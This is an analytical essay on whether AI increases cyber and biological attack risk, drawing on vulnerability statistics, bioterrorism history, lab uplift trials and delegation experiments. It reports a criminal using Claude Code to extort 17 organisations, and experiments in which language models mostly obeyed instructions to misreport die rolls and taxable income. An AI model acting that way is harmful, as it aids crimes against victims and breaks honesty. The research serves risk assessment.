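A company that finds a flaw in its own software usually writes the patch before announcing the problem, and under Project Glasswing, Anthropic reports flaws privately and gives maintainers time to fix them. A CVE disclosed this way is less useful to a criminal than a flaw nobody else knows about. The 45 per cent rise in CVEs therefore did not give attackers 45 per cent more opportunities, and it may eventually leave them with fewer, because each installed patch removes a flaw. The exploited share fell partly because defenders added flaws to the catalogue that attackers never had much chance to use.

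It is also unclear how much of the rise in disclosures AI caused. Garrity found 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had attributed to AI-assisted discovery. VulnCheck's figures imply about 11,000 more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year, so the known AI discoveries could explain at most a tenth of the increase. The true share is certainly higher, because CVE records have no standard label for AI. Cloud companies also often fix AI-discovered flaws without requesting a CVE. A few suppliers, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, accounted for many of the year's disclosures.

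Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3 per cent. Garrity treats this as roughly equal to the overall rate of 1.4 per cent and concludes that AI-found flaws are not especially likely to be exploited. But with only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.2 per cent.

The two percentages also measure different things, because the overall rate divides all newly exploited flaws, including very old ones, by the number of new CVEs. Of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited only about 0.6 per cent within 31 days. So AI-found flaws may have been around twice as likely to be exploited as other recent flaws, though some of the AI-found flaws had been public for longer than 31 days.

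A higher rate would fit Google's finding that half of the flaws it thought AI had discovered let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Google attributes this mostly to defenders pointing their AI agents at critical software, so the model need not be especially good at finding the flaws attackers want.

### What the counts leave out

Only 38 per cent of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in 2025 had shown signs of exploitation within 31 days of publication, and 36 per cent took more than a year. Most attacks on flaws published in the summer of 2026 may therefore not have happened yet, or may have gone unnoticed. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only zero-days that someone has detected and disclosed, and it revises its totals when old incidents come to light.

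Both datasets count vulnerabilities, not victims. A flaw adds one to the total whether an attacker uses it against one embassy or 10,000 small businesses. If AI let criminals reach ten times as many companies through the same flaws, neither count would change.

Incident counts would be better evidence, but recent counts are small. Pogorelec reports that in the ten countries with the most reported incidents, ransomware incidents against governments rose from 48 in the second quarter of 2026 to 55 in the third, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

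A count of software flaws can miss much of how AI helps attackers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped to break into networks, decide which data to take and write the ransom demands, work that would normally have taken several people.

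The case supports Saxe's view that criminals can reach their goals without a supply of new flaws. It is less reassuring about AI, because the criminal was already willing and the model greatly increased how many organisations one person could attack. Labour had been scarce, and a test of whether a model can discover new vulnerabilities would not have measured how much labour it saves. Anthropic could report the case only because the criminal used a model the company monitored. Someone who ran an open model on their own computers would have left no such record.

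## The record of biological attacks and the number of people who could carry one out

Biological attacks are so rare that researchers have to rely on counts that span decades and on the details of a few cases, whereas software attacks are common enough for them to compare one half-year with the next.

### Counting the attacks

The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. According to *Going Viral*, 38 of them, or about one in 5,000, involved biological weapons. Another search of the same database for the same years found 33 biological attacks, which killed nine people and injured 806. The two counts probably differ because researchers classified borderline cases differently.

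One incident in Oregon in 1984 caused about 750 of the 806 injuries, and the anthrax letters of 2001 caused five of the nine deaths. The other four deaths seem to conflict with Olvera's count of one fatal attack since the 1980s, unless they happened earlier or she does not class the incidents that caused them as bioterrorism.

Broader definitions raise the total only a little. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* uses a database for 1990 to 2020 that includes planned and threatened violence but excludes crimes with no ideological motive. The database attributes 19 deaths to biological agents and 965 to chemical ones.

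In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a study for the US National Defense University, Carus (1998) searched public sources for every case since 1900 in which someone illicitly used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. The revised edition covers cases through the end of 2000. Carus calls a case terrorism if the motive was political, religious, ecological or otherwise ideological, and a crime if it was something like revenge or money. He looked into 269 cases and could confirm 180.

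| | Terrorist | Criminal | Other or uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

Three-quarters of the confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes, which take no biological skill. Without them, 14 terrorist cases remain for the whole century. In eight of these, the group apparently acquired an agent. Five groups used one or tried to, and only one of the five is known to have hurt anybody.

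Carus concludes that biological agents are difficult to use and that the people who wanted mass casualties lacked the capability. Four of the five groups that got as far as an attack caused no confirmed harm, which supports his conclusion. But few groups ever seriously tried. There were fourteen serious cases in a hundred years, compared with hundreds of thousands of terrorist events in the later decades alone. The expected difficulty may have put some groups off.

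Criminals used biological agents three times as often as terrorists did, and their most common known motive was murder. Carus describes Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese doctor who was angry about his treatment as a trainee and allegedly infected colleagues and patients. He may also have wanted cases for his own research. Suzuki had medical training and access, but his grievance was personal and his alleged victims were people around him.

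### Three attacks and what limited them

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that hoped to seize control of the country, had the motive, money and staff for a biological attack. Carus compares its resources to those of some governments, and its members included scientists, some trained in microbiology. It was willing to commit mass murder, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people by releasing the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. Its attempts at biological attacks hurt nobody, and Carus found no evidence that it had produced any pathogen or toxin.

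Aum tried to make biological weapons and failed, which is the best single piece of evidence that they are hard to make. But its leader gave important work to loyal followers and demanded quick results, so poor management may explain as much of the failure as poor knowledge. An AI model that answered technical questions would have helped with the knowledge, but the group ignored its own experts and might have ignored the model too.

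The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, required no such organisation. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, had sent them on his own. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Research Council found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

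If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of experience, a well-equipped laboratory and official permission to work with dangerous material. He needed no uplift, and a test of what novices can do would not have measured the threat he posed. The case also shows that long training does not filter out everyone who is prepared to kill. After 2001 the United States spent heavily on defence against biological attack, which gave many more people the relevant skill and access, and no similar attack followed. That suggests the first attacker was unusual in his willingness rather than his skill. But the government also tightened its checks on laboratory staff in those years, which may have kept out or deterred a second attacker.

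In Oregon the attackers were members of the Rajneeshee religious group, which had built a large commune in a rural county. They wanted to make the residents of a nearby town, The Dalles, too ill to vote in an upcoming election. In September 1984 they contaminated food in restaurants there. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

This attack took far less skill than Aum's programme, so a great many people must have been able to do something similar. Yet no terrorist group is known to have repeated it on that scale in more than forty years. Few people have a reason to give a whole town food poisoning, and Carus thought the circumstances were unlikely to recur.

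The three cases suggest that a single base rate for "biological attacks" combines harms that are rare for different reasons. Many people could probably carry out a crude, local attack, so such attacks are probably rare because few people want to commit them. An attack meant to kill thousands seems to demand much more skill and organisation, and the few groups known to have wanted one failed. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* similarly rates a crude, small attack as likely and the risk of a sophisticated one with mass deaths as low.

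### Two estimates of how many people are able

Turning these counts into a rate per capable person requires an estimate of how many people could carry out an attack. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse the published genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70 people.

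Both started with everyone who works in the field and then removed those who lacked something.

| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | About 100,000 life-science faculty and doctoral students | 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry scientists and technicians |
| Have the right equipment | 20 to 30% | 10% |
| Have or could work out the key knowledge | About a third | 10% |
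| Could work unsupervised for long enough | Not applied | 1% |
| Result | 6,000 to 10,000 | 40 to 70 |

The two results differ by a factor of roughly 150, and almost all of that comes from the row about supervision. Montague assumed that the work would take hundreds of days and that only 1 person in 100 could continue it in a laboratory without anyone noticing. Sharkey did not make this deduction. Without it, Montague's estimate would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's.

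The estimates are not quite that close, because Montague counted industry as well as universities. Sharkey thought the private sector could make his own total one and a half to three times as high, between 9,000 and 30,000. When both counts include industry, the experts still differ by a factor of about two to four over knowledge and equipment. They also disagree about how hard the most difficult part of the work is. But their largest disagreement is over whether colleagues would notice somebody using the laboratory at night, which has little to do with skill.

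How much the historical record can show about skilled people's willingness to attack depends greatly on how many of them there are. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 able people attacked each year and that every attack succeeded. With Sharkey's estimate of 8,000 able people, there would have been about 160 attacks over twenty years. No attacks of this kind are known, so if Sharkey is right, the true share must be far lower than 1 in 1,000. With Montague's estimate of 55, we would expect about one attack in twenty years, with a one-in-three chance of seeing none. In that case, the lack of known attacks is very little evidence of how willing skilled people are.

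The same gap appears in the upper limits from the rule of three. With 95 per cent confidence, twenty years without an attack would rule out a rate above about one attack a year per 53,000 able people on Sharkey's estimate, but only a rate above about one per 370 on Montague's. If a million more Americans became fully able and were no more willing than the present group, those limits would allow up to 19 attacks a year on Sharkey's estimate and 2,700 on Montague's.

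Montague's small estimate looks reassuring today, but it could grow by a larger factor than Sharkey's. How much AI could raise it depends on which limits AI removes. If a model gave every scientist in the starting groups the missing knowledge and changed nothing else, Sharkey's total would rise about threefold, to between 20,000 and 30,000, and Montague's would rise tenfold, to only 400 to 700. A model's advice would not provide laboratory equipment or let a scientist work away from colleagues. Olvera points out that robots and automated laboratories could reduce the competence an attacker needs, and they might also loosen the other limits.

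Neither expert counted people outside biology. A novice with a very good model would still need equipment and privacy, and may be less likely than a doctoral student to get either.

### Why a capable person might not try

Some of the restraint comes from the drawbacks of biological weapons. As Olvera's practitioners said, an attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and easier weapons serve almost any purpose better. Terrorists' choices support this. The Global Terrorism Database lists 292 attacks from 1970 to 2019 in which a chemical was the main weapon, about nine times the number of biological attacks. The chemical attacks killed 284 people. Aum tried both, but only its chemical attacks killed people. But these figures reflect difficulty as well as preference, because a group may choose chemicals only because it cannot make anything else.

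The people who did choose biology often had a reason that most terrorists don't share. Carus found that nearly all bioterrorists wanted to keep their use of an agent secret, and that several groups considered using one to kill a particular person and make the death look natural. Most terrorists want the public to know what they did and why, so an outbreak that passes for ordinary disease is useless to them. Even if they claimed responsibility for the outbreak, it might kill their own supporters.

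This restraint could weaken. Olvera raises the possibility of future weapons that affect some groups of people and spare others, which would make them more attractive to certain attackers. If AI helped develop such weapons, it would make some attackers more willing to use biological weapons as well as more able to. Nobody has shown that weapons of this kind are feasible.

There is also a strong taboo against biological weapons. Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, and many people who accept bombs and guns as a part of war are disgusted by the deliberate spread of disease. A group that depends on donations and sympathy has to take this into account. Even Dark Harvest, which left contaminated soil outside a British weapons research centre as a protest, apparently did not want to hurt anyone.

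But the taboo is weakest among the people who would do the most damage. R.I.S.E., a small American group of the early 1970s, planned to kill most of the human race so that mankind could start again. Its members and Aum's leaders did not worry about public opinion.

Attackers risk being discovered before an attack and punished after it. Punishment is neither quick nor certain, since investigators took almost seven years to settle on Ivins, and the Rajneeshees' role in Oregon came to light only the year after the attack. Discovery beforehand matters to every attacker, even a suicidal one, because it means failure. A long project in a shared laboratory gives colleagues, suppliers and the police many chances to notice something. If AI shortened the project, it would reduce the risk of early discovery even for people who already had the necessary skill.

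### The argument that organisation is the real barrier

Both of Olvera's experts counted individuals. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in biological weapons at George Mason University, would probably say that individuals are the wrong thing to count. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) she argues that the main obstacles are hands-on knowledge and organisation, and that access to materials and published information matters much less. Her evidence comes mostly from the Soviet and American weapons programmes. Scientists there learned much of what they needed by working beside one another, and written instructions often failed to convey that knowledge to people at a new site. Secrecy made the problem worse by separating people who could have helped each other.

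If she is right, fewer people could carry out a biological attack than any count of qualified people suggests, and such attacks have been rare more because they are hard than because capable people chose not to try. Aum fits her account well. It had qualified people and plenty of money but never became an effective research team.

The argument is weaker for small attacks. The state programmes wanted reliable weapons in large quantities, which is far harder than carrying out a single attack. The FBI believed that Ivins acted alone, but he is only a partial exception because he worked at an institution that had built up its expertise over decades. Jia and colleagues, who call the tacit knowledge barrier a myth, also have a simpler attack in mind than the ones the Soviet Union prepared for, so the two sides may disagree less than they appear to.

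For AI, the important question in this dispute is how much of the hands-on knowledge a model can put into words. Laboratory trials with novices partly test this. A trial in which each volunteer works alone on a set task cannot test the rest of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim, which is about how a group recruits, shares what it learns and survives its failures.

### What Anthropic and MI5 have reported

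Companies that run AI models can now see some of the people who seek help with dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which the company blocked scientists over work that could support biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

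The help they got varied. In one of the virus cases, the safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to weak models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In another, a newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

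All five of Anthropic's cases therefore concern people who already had skill and mostly gained speed from Claude, though these are only the people seen so far on one company's service. By contrast, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts who worried most that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled people and states. Of these experts, 70 per cent thought that AI already made the development of a biological weapon meaningfully more likely or would do so within two or three years.

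The users' intent remains unknown. Several hid their locations, and one asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), for *Anthropic report*, that such secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable may simply want the best tools for their careers. The pathogens are current threats to public health, so there are ordinary reasons to study them. Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions before judging whether the work belonged to a weapons programme, and chat records contain little of that information.

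Individual scientists' intent may also matter less than it seems. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A state that hides a project's purpose can use the skills of people who would refuse to knowingly build a weapon. So we can't infer what a government could do from estimates of how few biologists would ever attack.

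The five cases cannot show how common such work is either, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody knows how many similar projects used other companies' models, or open models that no company monitors. The report also supports Anthropic's case for giving the strongest biological tools only to verified users, although that does not make the individual findings less credible.

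MI5, Britain's domestic security service, sees the problem differently because it looks for people who want to attack. Its director general, Ken McCallum, said in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists would develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) takes its headline from the same warning. EconoTimes reports that McCallum also said the outcome he feared had not yet happened, and that MI5 had set up a centre that year to assess threats from AI.

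McCallum did disclose that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods, so some people in Britain who want to carry out an attack already use AI to help them. He gave no number, and the published accounts don't link them to biology. If they were planning attacks with knives, vehicles or explosives, their cases would support Olvera's point that AI helps with the easier weapons too.

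### Attempts missing from the record

Intelligence services know of plots that never reach a public database, and they probably miss some attempts too. Other plots become public only because the police made an arrest. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* describes a man in Cologne who followed an online video and had made a significant amount of a toxin by 2018, when police arrested him before he could use it. If they had charged him with something else and said little about it, the case might never have appeared in any count.

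Failed attacks are also easy to miss. Aum tried to carry out biological attacks for years before 1995, but nobody outside the group recognised them as attacks until the sarin attack led police to investigate the group. If Aum had given up after its biological failures, researchers might still not know that it had tried. The secrecy that Carus noticed among bioterrorists makes even a successful attack hard to recognise, since doctors may mistake it for a natural outbreak. No official account of the Rajneeshee poisonings appeared until 1997.

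Other errors inflate the count of biological attacks. Carus (2015), in *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, found that some supposed uses of biological weapons never took place or rest on poor evidence.

If some failed attempts went unrecorded, people were more willing to try, and the task was harder, than the record suggests. If there had been 140 serious terrorist attempts in the twentieth century instead of 14, and still only one that hurt people, the success rate would fall from 1 in 14 to 1 in 140, and lack of skill would look much more like the main reason attacks are rare. Plots that the police stopped early also show willingness, but they are little evidence of difficulty, because nobody found out whether the plotters would have succeeded. An unrecognised success would mean that the task was easier than it seems. Security services hold some of the information needed to distinguish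 these cases, and a published count of foiled biological plots, with the stage each had reached, would be more useful than another search of the public databases.

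## Controlled experiments: does AI give people skill, and does it weaken their restraint?

Unlike historians of terrorism, experimenters can give an AI system to some people, keep it from others, and compare what the two groups achieve. Most of these experiments have measured skill, but a few have measured honesty, which is the closest researchers have come to testing restraint.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

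*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a working laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had spent no more than two weeks on the relevant kinds of laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests were off.

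The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. Staff taught them laboratory safety but no biology, so they had to find out for themselves which methods and materials to use.

Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance: how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three-quarters of the time (P = 0.759).

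In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. Almost all of them expected more success in both groups than there was.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
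| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people succeeded, so the main result is imprecise. The true success rate with language models could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

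The language model group tended to do better on the easier measures. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in a dish), 68.8 per cent of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and unlikely to be due to chance. The language model group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps. For all but one, more of the language model group than the internet group got that far.

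The researchers then pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had chosen in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that mid-2025 models did not have a large effect.

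### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Beginners can fail because their instructions are wrong or because they cannot carry them out. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to tell these causes apart.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked at one task that began with a decision on a computer, before any hands-on work. They found that only 29 people in the language model group had started the practical work from a plan that could have succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 as making the right choice, and because only 12 of them completed the task, the rest seemed to have lacked hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

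The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56). If all 60 people who requested materials had begun with a sound plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed a model's mistakes may also have been more careful at the bench.

This was the only one of the five tasks in which the language model group did worse than the internet group. Bad advice may have harmed some people's results more than good advice improved them. Beginners were also poor at asking for help. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did, and no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift, though correct answers to old questions don't show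 that the newer models would help people do the lab work.

Repeating the trial would be slow. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts its cost at $1.9 million, about the same as a leading written test of biology, but says it took four people more than a year. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then the developers had released better models.

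### Better plans on paper

Trials that stop at a written plan are cheaper and have found larger effects. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

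The internet group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, a 2.53-fold gain. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a 1.7-fold gain. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so a high score did not mean the plan would have worked.

Anthropic regarded a gain of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and a gain of five times or more as a significant additional risk. The result for Opus 4 was below the lower figure, but close enough that the company released the model with stronger safeguards. However, a fivefold gain was impossible in this trial because the internet group scored 25 per cent, and a perfect score is only four times that. The ratio depends on how well people do without AI, so a trial that recruited more capable people would have an even lower maximum gain.

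The same limit applies in the laboratory. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect model could not have doubled the success rate. But for the three core tasks together, the rate could have risen about fifteenfold.

Results on computer-based biology tasks also differ from results in the lab. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people with no real background in biology on eight sets of questions and programming tasks. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. But someone answering a written question may have done little more than copy the model's answer, which is not possible when working with living cells.

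Anthropic has since become more worried. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The company holds this judgement with some uncertainty, and bases it on the model's abilities rather than on an observed rate of success among people who used it.

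### How much depends on tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as the feel of a delicate movement or the sense that an experiment is going wrong. Sceptics about AI and biological weapons often argue that a chatbot cannot pass on this knowledge.

Jia and colleagues, writing for SecureBio in October 2026, object that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They think a beginner can learn the basic manual techniques within weeks, even without a teacher, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual covers takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, though not to the simplest kinds of misuse. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer living organisms.

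These numbers support their claim that basic skills are common, but they also imply that many people already have the skills to do harm and don't use them, which leaves AI less room to add more such people.

The opposing view has evidence too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It states that skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge for an untrained person. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Watching someone do a task apparently taught beginners things that text did not. But the videos were free and available long before the models, so this tacit knowledge was already fairly accessible.

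The trial's results support each side on a different point. Across both groups, 95 of the 153 beginners succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Only nine completed all three core tasks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that an earlier pilot by the company, with eight people and simpler tasks, found no uplift because everybody did well. Beginners seem to pick up single techniques quickly but struggle with long sequences in which every part has to work.

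Long sequences also call for decisions about what to do next, and AI systems are still weak at these. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) asked AI agents what scientists should do next in 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint but a novice probably could not, which is one reason to expect AI to help trained people more, at least for now.

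Even trained researchers get less help from AI with laboratory work than with desk work, according to a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall reports on in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The survey also found that researchers use AI a great deal.

None of these trials tested the organisational barrier that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, which may have contributed to Aum Shinrikyo's failure. Active Site also supplied the equipment and materials, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show whether beginners could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

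### The volunteers already had a goal

People in an uplift trial agree to attempt the task before the trial starts. Active Site's participants received hourly pay, a bonus for completing the study and clear instructions on what to achieve. They broke no law and hurt nobody. The trial did not measure whether they would have done similar work in order to kill people.

Random assignment makes this limitation unavoidable because it spreads every personal trait, including any wish to cause harm, about evenly between the two groups. A difference in results must therefore come from the AI, which makes the estimate of skill trustworthy. But the estimated uplift could be the same whether the 153 participants were pacifists or would-be terrorists.

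The participants were also paid, so the study doesn't test whether they would have persisted on their own, as a real attacker would have to. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but 25 of them dropped out or missed too many to count as having completed the study. Someone working in secret, unpaid and afraid of arrest, might well give up sooner, though a fanatic might not. Anthropic lists persistence, tacit knowledge and access to materials among the things its planning trials leave out.

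In the internet group, which worked without AI, five of the 76 members learned the core tasks in two months with a good laboratory, free information and no teacher. With so few successes, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 per cent. The tasks were simpler than a real project and the virus was harmless, so these five were not able to carry out an attack. But if one beginner in fifteen can get this far without AI, many more people could acquire much of the skill than have ever tried to use it for harm, and most of them have never had the laboratory, the time or the desire to try.

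More people in the language model group started each task, a minor finding that bears on willingness. Perhaps the models made the first step less daunting. Outside a trial, the same help could lead people who now expect to fail to try. But everyone in the trial had already agreed to try, so the effect on people who have not agreed could be larger, smaller or zero.

The study also found that, over the eight weeks, participants with language models came to think the models had helped them less, while participants without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. People who have never relied on a model for such work may therefore overrate it. If would-be attackers overrate it too, police could see more failed plots before they see more successful ones.

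### Cheating through a machine

Researchers can test whether AI makes people more willing to cheat for a few cents, though they cannot ethically run the same test for murder. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a game that needs no skill. Participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported the numbers, and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

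Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple computer program report for them. They instructed it by writing an exact rule for each number, choosing a set of examples for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the rolls were reported | Share of people who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| By the participants themselves | 95% |
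| By a program following exact rules | about 75% |
| By a program trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| By a program given a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Anyone can report a six, so ability was the same in all four conditions. The conditions differed in how plainly a person had to spell out the lie. Writing "if the die shows one, report six" makes the intention to lie fairly clear, while a person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were nearly the same.

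The 15 per cent figure probably exaggerates the drop in honesty. Only the setting at the very end of the dial counted as honest, and anyone who stopped one notch short counted as a partial cheat. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the size of the reported numbers instead, and their main findings held. The stakes were also tiny, and many people who would cheat a research budget out of 25 cents would not cheat a pensioner.

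People usually instruct a chatbot in words, which leaves less room for vagueness than a dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human helper and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the share with exact rules, and people asked for no more cheating from the machine than from the human. In a fourth study, about reporting taxable income, participants did ask for slightly more cheating from the machine. They wanted it to declare 82.9 per cent of their earnings, compared with 85 per cent for a human helper.

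The human and AI helpers themselves differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human helpers obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although refusing cost them money. Language models obeyed about 95 per cent of the time in the dice game and 60 per cent in the tax task. Models cheated less when told that they were not permitted to misreport, particularly when the warning came at the end of the user's message. In the dice game, three of the four models still usually cheated after a general reminder about fairness. In the tax task, a reminder at the end of the user's message made every model except Llama mostly honest.

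The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the request was for a petty lie. Developers train models much harder to refuse help with weapons, so models are unlikely to comply with 95 per cent of requests for a pathogen. The results are more relevant to fraud, because someone can tell an agent to make as much money as possible and avoid thinking about how it will do so, whereas it is difficult to start an epidemic unintentionally.

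Other experiments on delegation had mixed results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people can cooperate better through artificial agents when a group faces a shared danger. The same paper cites earlier work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people were about as generous when a partner had chosen to hand a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random. That study measured how people react to someone else's delegation, so it does not contradict Köbis and colleagues. The experiments do not support a general claim that AI weakens moral restraint. The effect depends on what people have to say to the machine and who is harmed.

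### Accomplices and effort

Anyone who needs help with a crime has to ask someone who may refuse or go to the police. If a scheme needs seven helpers and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of informing, it stays secret 48 per cent of the time. If AI did the work of five of the helpers, that figure would rise to 81 per cent and, in Becker's terms, the chance of conviction would fall.

Köbis and colleagues tested part of this when they showed that human helpers refuse far more often than models do. But their helpers were strangers following instructions for small payments, whereas criminals pick accomplices they expect to agree. The experiments also did not test whether helpers would inform on the person who asked for help. A frightened friend might go to the police, while a machine does not do so on its own, though Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to one may leave more evidence.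 A company that monitors its models can read the conversation and block the user, but an attacker who runs an open model at home avoids that monitoring as well as the risk of a friend informing.

How far AI can replace accomplices also depends on the crime. A model can write ransom notes and sort stolen files, so a lone fraudster may need nobody else. It cannot yet do the physical work in a laboratory, where colleagues might still notice an unexplained project at night. AI therefore probably weakens this restraint more in cybercrime than in biology.

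Effort restrains people too. Each additional victim normally takes more work, and a project that lasts for months gives the person time to lose interest or reconsider. The case of the criminal who used Claude Code to steal from at least 17 organisations suggests that AI can sharply cut the work per victim. But this is a single case with no comparison group, and nobody knows how many of the 17 the same person would have attacked without AI. A trial could measure the time AI saves on a harmless version of the work, but it would be much harder to find out how many people now avoid crime because it is tedious.

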